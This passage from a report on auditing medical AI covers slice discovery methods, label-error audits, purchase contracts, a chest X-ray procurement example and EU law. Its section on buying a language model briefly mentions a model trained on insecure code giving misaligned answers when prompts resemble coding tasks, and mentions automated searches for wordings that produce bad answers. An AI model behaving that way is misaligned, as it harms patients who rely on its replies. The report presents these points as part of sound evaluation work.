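Much of this gap may come from the method rather than from a serious fault in the data. The method weighted the model's predictions heavily (γ = 50), so it tended to group lesions with similar predictions. Because malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, any group made up mainly of lesions that the model called malignant will consist mostly of false alarms and have very low accuracy. Grouping by recorded attributes such as age doesn't use the predictions, so it can't produce a gap in this way.

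A test with artificial marks is better evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. The researchers added two kinds of mark to chest X-rays, each associated with the disease label, and treated only one kind as recorded. Breaking results down by the recorded mark missed the much larger performance gap caused by the hidden mark. The groups the method discovered did show this gap, and those that matched the hidden mark most closely reflected the model's performance most accurately.

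Discovered groups can also be hard to interpret. The chest X-ray groups didn't correspond well to age, sex or ethnicity, and the skin groups matched lesion size and colour better than any patient characteristic. A group that no one can describe is difficult to act on, because a developer can't ask a hospital for more examples of it.

### Better descriptions and different features

Written reports can help explain a group. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) gave Domino radiologists' reports and scanner records as well as X-rays. They made one view of the chest rare among the positive training images. When Domino used images alone, 62% of the top-ranked images came from the weak group, compared with 91% when it used the scanner records, which include the view.

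Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal X-rays and trained a model on them. Of the seven combinations of images, reports and records, only three did better than the baseline of looking at all the model's errors together. Images alone scored 66.7%, compared with 67.2% for the baseline, and reports combined with scanner records did best at 74.4%. The test sets had only 300 images, and the results improved when the weak group made up 30% of the images instead of 20%.

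The word "portable" stood out in the reports for the discovered groups. Portable X-rays are taken from the front, so the word still pointed towards the mislabelled view. The same analysis of all the errors together produced only the word "normal".

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which forms groups that people can interpret by estimating unrecorded properties, such as age bracket, camera and focus, from the images themselves. It uses a small set of images with known values to correct its probabilities, and leaves out groups that are too small. The researchers used these groups to retrain models with five existing methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although average accuracy across the classes fell in four. CAPRA can find groups whose defining properties were never recorded, but only if someone has listed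 those properties for it to examine.

An embedding can also leave out the cause of a failure. Image models learn to recognise an object despite changes in sharpness or noise, so their embeddings may contain little information about either. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) instead groups X-rays by their frequency profile, which measures how much of each image is broad shapes and how much is fine detail. A blurred X-ray has less fine detail than a sharp one of the same chest.

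AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and with the same share of disease, in some cases nearly twice as much. The images came from four collections, so the profiles may partly reflect which hospital each image came from. The comparison with random groups is still useful because accuracy in small groups varies by chance. If a model is 90% accurate on every kind of case and someone divides 2,000 cases into 100 random groups of 20, there is a 68% chance that at least one group will have an accuracy of 70% or less. A search for errors will find such groups even more easily, so any group it finds needs a test on new cases as well as a correction for the number of groups.

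### Hard cases and misleading cues

A low score may only mean that the cases are difficult. OODSelect, the search behind the chest X-ray result in which better models tended to do worse on 55,000 images, helps to separate difficulty from a misleading cue. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new cases each model got right. The program then selects the cases that minimise

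corr(accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on selected cases) + λ × (S − number selected)²

where S is the number of cases wanted and λ sets the penalty for missing that number.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar data. All three get an impossible or mislabelled image wrong, so it reveals no difference between them. An image that only the 90% model gets wrong is more suspicious, because whatever made that model better on familiar data may have caused the error. The researchers confirmed that accuracy on the most often misclassified images had almost no correlation with accuracy on familiar data, unlike accuracy on the images OODSelect chose. They also checked the chosen images on models that had not been used to select them.

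The affected subset ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to 77% of the chest X-rays. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. That is possible, but the researchers counted any subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which is only a moderate tendency for better models to do worse on the subset.

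OODSelect doesn't find bad training records, and it requires training hundreds of models, which few organisations can do. The team has released the subsets it found, so others can test a single model on them. Unusual conditions of the lung's lining appeared in 68% of the selected chest X-rays, compared with 61% overall, so a human reviewer could start by examining those cases.

### From a failing slice to a confirmed fault

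A discovered slice consists of test cases, whereas a data fault is in the training records. An investigator can connect the two in five steps:

1. Write a description of the slice and collect new cases that fit it. Have experts label them without seeing the model's answers, and measure the model again. If the gap disappears, the original result came from chance or from wrong test labels.
2. Find the training records that fit the description. If there are very few, scarcity may be enough to explain the failure.
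3. Draw a random sample of these records and another of similar records outside the slice. Have experts check both without telling them which is which. Thirty errors in 100 records against two in 100 would be strong evidence of a labelling fault.
4. Look at the records on which the experts disagree. If they disagree about most of the slice, the cases are probably hard. If they agree with nearly all the labels, look for a misleading cue, such as a chest drain.
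5. Correct the wrong labels, retrain, and test on the new cases from the first step. For comparison, retrain another copy after correcting the same number of wrong labels elsewhere.

Following this order saves money because most of the suspected groups should drop out before anyone retrains a model. The first step might be enough for the 738 skin lesions. Dermatologists could check whether the 721 benign labels are right, and the developer could compare the group's false alarm rate with the rate for other lesions that the model also called malignant. If the labels are right and the group's rate is no higher, the group is a by-product of the search method and gives no reason to repair the training data.

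## What can a buyer test and demand before accepting a model?

Buyers seldom see the records of how a model was trained. They can find many failures without these records, but they need them to trace a failure to wrong training labels. How much buyers can learn about the causes of failures therefore depends on what the supplier, the company that trained or sells the model, will show them.

### Four levels of access

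| Access | Faults the buyer can find | Faults the buyer can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Poor performance on any slice for which it has test cases | Failures on untested slices, and the cause of any failure | Experts' time to label the test cases |
| Queries and supplier documents | Also groups with few or no records, doubtful labelling methods, and heavy filtering | Errors that the supplier never measured or doesn't disclose | A few more days of reading |
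| Independent auditor with access to the data | Also wrong labels in particular slices, and sources that are worse than others | Whether a fault caused a failure, and traits hidden in normal-looking records | Hundreds of hours of expert time |
| Full data and retraining | Also which suspected records cause a failure | Causes that nobody suspects | Small for an image classifier, but prohibitive for a large language model |

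Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) argue in *The medical algorithmic audit* that an auditor gets most of the benefit of full access just by sending new cases to a model and reading its outputs. They consider access to the complete training data a low priority because a model's errors on those data are a poor guide to its errors in a hospital.

An auditor can use the training data to recheck labels, which helps to explain a failure and repair it. A tester can also use the data to choose questions for a language model. For example, a tester who knew that all the fish recipes in a training set were poisonous could try questions about the sea.

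Documents are most useful for deciding which slices to test. A datasheet describes how people collected, processed and labelled a dataset, so it might show that only 40 of 100,000 X-rays came from children. Liu and colleagues think developers should provide datasheets whenever possible, since a datasheet doesn't reveal the data itself.

An auditor with access to the records can check whether the documents are accurate. Checking 385 records in each of ten slices, at three minutes a record, would take about 190 hours. If the model is a large language model, the auditor could probably afford to repeat only the fine-tuning, which would not reveal faults from pretraining.

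### What to put in the contract

A buyer can ask the supplier for four things before it signs:

- **Error rates for the training labels**, broken down by data source, annotator or labelling tool, date, and high-risk group. Each rate should come with the number of records checked.
- **The worst slice beside the average**, both for the labels and for the model's test results.
- **An account of how the supplier chose the slices**, including any divisions of the data that it tried and left out.
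- **A list of what the supplier filtered out**, with the number of records in each slice before and after.

A useful entry might state that experts checked 400 labels on X-rays of patients lying down and found 31 wrong, an error rate of 7.8% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 11%). The buyer would learn much less from an overall claim such as "Label accuracy exceeds 98%."

The supplier should also combine these categories where it can, because a breakdown by annotator alone would not reveal a disease that all the annotators missed in the same kind of patient.

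The buyer needs to know how the supplier chose its slices, because the supplier could divide the data in 20 ways and report only the division with the smallest gaps. Filtering can also hide a weakness. Suppose a supplier discards 3% of its X-rays as too blurred, including 40% of those taken at the bedside. If it filters the test set in the same way, the results will be weak evidence of how the model will perform on very sick patients. Liu and colleagues recommend a data flow diagram that shows such exclusions and lets an auditor trace the discarded records.

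The contract should also let the buyer test the model on the buyer's own cases, with extra cases of the most dangerous kinds, and repeat the tests after every update. The buyer should have the right to reject a model that fails the limit for any one slice, however good its average.

### A hospital buys a chest X-ray reader

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) so that radiologists can read those X-rays first. The supplier reports an AUC of 0.97. The hospital takes 60,000 chest X-rays a year, and 3% of them, or 1,800, show a pneumothorax.

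The hospital first lists what could go wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring each risk by its severity, its frequency, and how easily staff would notice the failure. The hospital might give a missed collapse in an untreated patient 4 out of 4 for severity and 2 for frequency, and a false alarm on a treated patient 1 for severity and 4 for frequency. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 8 and 4, so the missed collapse comes first. The scores only rank the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety.

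The hospital then chooses five slices. Four are groups of patients at its main site, divided by whether they have a chest drain, how large the collapse is, and whether they are lying down. The fifth is the patients at an outlying clinic with an older scanner. This step is needed even if a model has done well at other hospitals. Jarvis reports that chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the lung's lining or an enlarged central chest cavity.

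A random sample would contain too few of the important cases. Only about 90 X-rays a year, or 0.15%, show an untreated collapse in a patient lying down at the main site, so 2,000 random X-rays would include about three. The hospital instead searches its archive for 200 cases of each kind, which takes a little over two years of records for the rarest kind. It searches CT reports as well as X-ray reports, because X-ray reports omit any collapse the radiologist missed. It also asks the supplier to confirm that none of these images were in the training data.

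The hospital adds 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax, including 200 that show a drain. Three radiologists label all 2,000 X-rays. At three minutes per reading, this takes 300 hours, or $60,000 if an hour costs $200. A smaller hospital would probably have to share the work with others.

The hospital decides to reject software that misses 20% or more of the cases in any slice. It uses 100 cases per slice for the first test, keeps the other 100 for a second, and allows at most 13 misses per slice. Software that really misses 20% of a slice has about a 5% chance of passing. Software that misses 10% has an 88% chance, and software that misses 5% will almost always pass.

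The software has to pass all five slices, so testing five makes decent software more likely to fail without making it easier for bad software to pass. Software that catches 90% of cases in every slice has only a 52% chance of passing all five. The hospital could reduce this problem by collecting more cases.

The hospital runs the software with the supplier's preset cut-off and gets these results.

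| Slice | Share of the hospital's pneumothorax cases | Missed, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main site, with a drain | 60% | 2 | Pass |
| Main site, upright, large, no drain | 15% | 4 | Pass |
| Main site, upright, small, no drain | 12% | 11 | Pass |
| Main site, lying down, no drain | 5% | 24 | Fail |
| Outlying clinic | 8% | 6 | Pass |

The software detects 95.2% of collapsed lungs when each kind of case is weighted by how common it is, but 76% in untreated patients lying down. It raises false alarms on 8.5% of X-rays that show a drain but no collapse, and on 7.5% of other X-rays without a collapse, so it doesn't seem to rely heavily on drains.

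The test can't show why the software misses these patients. A collapse is harder to see when a patient is lying down, and the training data may have contained few such cases or wrong labels for them. The supplier's documents show that it had thousands of X-rays of patients lying down, and that software extracted the labels from written reports.

An independent auditor then picks training X-rays of patients whose CT scan on the same day showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The labels missed it in 31 of 100 patients X-rayed lying down and in 4 of 100 X-rayed upright. Some of the reports mentioned only the "deep sulcus sign", which indicates a pneumothorax in a patient lying down, and the labelling software didn't recognise the phrase.

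The supplier corrects the labels and retrains. The hospital tests the new version in all five slices, using the cases it had kept back, because the repair could have made another slice worse. The hospital should also limit how many times the supplier can attempt the test. Even with fresh cases each time, software that catches only 80% of one slice would have up to a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

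If the supplier won't repair the software, the hospital can limit its use to upright patients. This works because staff know a patient's position before the software reads the X-ray. Liu and colleagues note that a hospital can't do this when staff can't identify the affected group in advance. They also warn that such exclusions might leave some groups with worse care.

The contract sets a "hard stop" for use after the purchase, a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the software. But at seven or eight cases a month, it could take a long time to notice a decline among patients lying down. Rerunning the labelled test set after each update is much quicker and costs almost nothing.

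### Buying a general language model

Suppose the same hospital buys a general language model to draft replies to patients' messages. Most messages have no single right answer, so experts have to write down what would make a reply dangerous, such as a wrong dose or a missed sign of suicidal intent. The slices might be messages about medicines, messages about children, messages in languages other than English, and messages from people in distress.

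The hospital also has to test the model in different contexts. It can ask each question plainly, then again inside the templates and instructions its software will use. A model trained partly on insecure code could answer every plain question well and still give misaligned answers when a prompt looked like a coding task. An automated search such as SURF can look for other wordings that produce bad answers, and it only needs to be able to query the model.

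If the hospital will tolerate one dangerous reply in 1,000 within a slice, it needs about 3,000 replies with none dangerous to be 95% confident that the model meets this limit. These should come from 3,000 different messages. Twenty replies to each of 150 messages would also make 3,000, but replies to the same message tend to succeed or fail together. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 290 independent replies.

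Another language model will probably have to grade so many replies. The hospital should have clinicians regrade some replies from every slice, because the grader may be least reliable on the same unusual messages as the model it grades.

The supplier probably can't give error rates for trillions of words of web text, but it can list the subjects, formats and sources in its fine-tuning and preference data, and report which contexts it tested. The contract should let the hospital stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own past replies, it is also supplying training data and needs to audit those replies.

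### Existing frameworks

The medical algorithmic audit has five stages: defining the intended use, mapping the risks, collecting documents and data, testing, and deciding what to do. The audit calls for tests on groups of patients, on types of cases that experts consider risky, and on any patterns found in the errors.

In the worked example, a hip fracture model, the auditor had the test data and the model itself, which is more than most buyers get. *The Lancet Digital Health*'s editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) lists the loss of sensitivity at the preset cut-off among the barriers to clinical use that the audit identified. A buyer with query access and the 81 X-rays from Stanford could have found that problem too.

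*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes STANDING Together, a set of 29 voluntary recommendations to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Under these recommendations, people who compile a health dataset should explain how they produced the labels and identify any at high risk of bias. Developers should report a model's performance, with its uncertainty, both overall and for each group of interest. They should also look for performance gaps in groups they had not chosen in advance.

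The recommendations therefore include performance figures by slice for the model, but only descriptions of the training labels. A dataset's documentation could describe one clinic's labels as doubtful without giving the number that are wrong.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), part 2 of the 5259 series, covers qualities including accuracy, balance, diversity and representativeness. An organisation picks the measures that suit its purpose, sets its own acceptance criteria, and reports whether the data meet them. A buyer could use this framework to demand a maximum error rate for each slice of the data. But because the organisation makes these choices, a supplier could choose to use a single figure for the whole dataset.

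The series builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 25024, which measures one kind of accuracy as the number of accurate values divided by the number that should be accurate. This ratio is an aggregate unless someone calculates it for each slice. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't explain how to decide whether a value is accurate, so two suppliers could report figures that aren't comparable.

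The certification company SGS offers certification to part 3 of the series, which covers how an organisation manages data quality. The requirements are generic, so a certificate is evidence of an orderly process but not of a low error rate in any particular slice of the data.

Researchers have tried several parts of the buyer's procedure, including the audit of the hip model, the subgroup limits that Seah and colleagues set for a commercial X-ray reader, and the SURF searches of commercial language models. The STANDING Together team tested its draft recommendations on reviews of datasets for COVID-19, mammography and heart failure.

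The complete procedure, which combines a purchase contract that sets separate limits for each slice with a confidential audit of the training labels, is still a proposal. Neither the medical algorithmic audit nor STANDING Together comes with evidence that buyers who follow it get safer models.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act doesn't require suppliers to give buyers label error rates by slice. Article 10 requires the training data for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Suppliers must also look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights.

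Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that suppliers can meet some of these criteria with a combination of datasets. A poor dataset might therefore be accepted if the combination as a whole meets those criteria.

Article 13 is more useful to a buyer because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. That wording doesn't clearly cover slices such as patients lying down or X-rays from an old scanner. The Act also requires the supplier to prepare a technical file for the authorities that includes accuracy for specific groups, but the supplier doesn't have to give it to buyers.

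These duties don't apply yet. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also lets the Commission limit some duties where a product's own safety law offers equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

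If a buyer turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original supplier will have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and provide access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such a change. A hospital that uses an X-ray reader as sold doesn't get these rights.

Other rules and guidance mostly ask for general statements.

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Figures by slice? |
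|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training content, for general-purpose models | The main sources of the training data and how the supplier processed them | No |
| California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026 | A public summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources, size, labels and cleaning | No |
| US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Recommendations on how to describe the data and report test results | Yes for performance in patient subgroups, but only descriptions for training labels |
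| White House memorandum M-25-22 on federal purchases of AI, April 2025 | Contract terms on matters such as data rights, dependence on one vendor, and continued testing | No |
| EU model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, 2025 | Optional clauses based on the AI Act, including its rules on data | No |

A buyer that wants label error rates by slice therefore has to negotiate for them. Large public buyers, such as a national health service, are in the best position to do this, because a supplier can't easily turn down their business.

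### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers may object that their data are trade secrets. Alderman and colleagues accept that commercial interests can conflict with openness, but argue that a summary is valuable even if the supplier doesn't share the data. A supplier can report an error rate for "contractor C" without revealing who that is. If a summary isn't enough, an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the records on the supplier's own computers, and give the buyer only the counts and error rates for each slice. The buyer should choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, because the supplier could otherwise pick a lenient one.

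Privacy is a stronger objection for small slices. A table entry for three patients with a rare disease at one clinic could identify them. The supplier can merge such a slice with a similar one in its report to the buyer and show the auditor the separate figures.

European buyers also need a legal basis to test for gaps by ethnicity or other sensitive traits. The amended AI Act lets them process data on these traits when strictly necessary to detect harmful bias, but they can't share the data with other parties under this provision. A hospital would have to run the test itself and send the supplier only the results.

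Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon argue that testing a short list of dangerous subsets would add little to the cost of developing a medical model. A developer that already has enough cases only has to label them, and one that has too few can look for more of that kind instead of collecting another ten thousand at random. They suggest that professional bodies, such as radiologists' associations, write the lists so that each hospital doesn't have to. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give no cost figures, and the cost is likely to be higher for rare diseases, where a single hospital may see only a few cases a year.

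A supplier may also worry that an honest report will make it look worse than a competitor that never checked. Alderman and colleagues suggest treating missing information as a limitation in itself. A buyer can apply this by asking every bidder to fill in the same table and giving no credit for blank entries.

A published list of slices could lead suppliers to concentrate on those and neglect the rest. Patients can benefit from this focus, for example if a supplier collects better X-rays of patients lying down because it expects a test. To discourage suppliers from neglecting other cases, the hospital can publish most of its slices and keep a few secret, changing them from year to year.

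The test images should stay secret, because a supplier could train on them and pass without improving on new patients. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital can forbid the supplier to keep the test images and can also send them mixed in with the day's ordinary X-rays.
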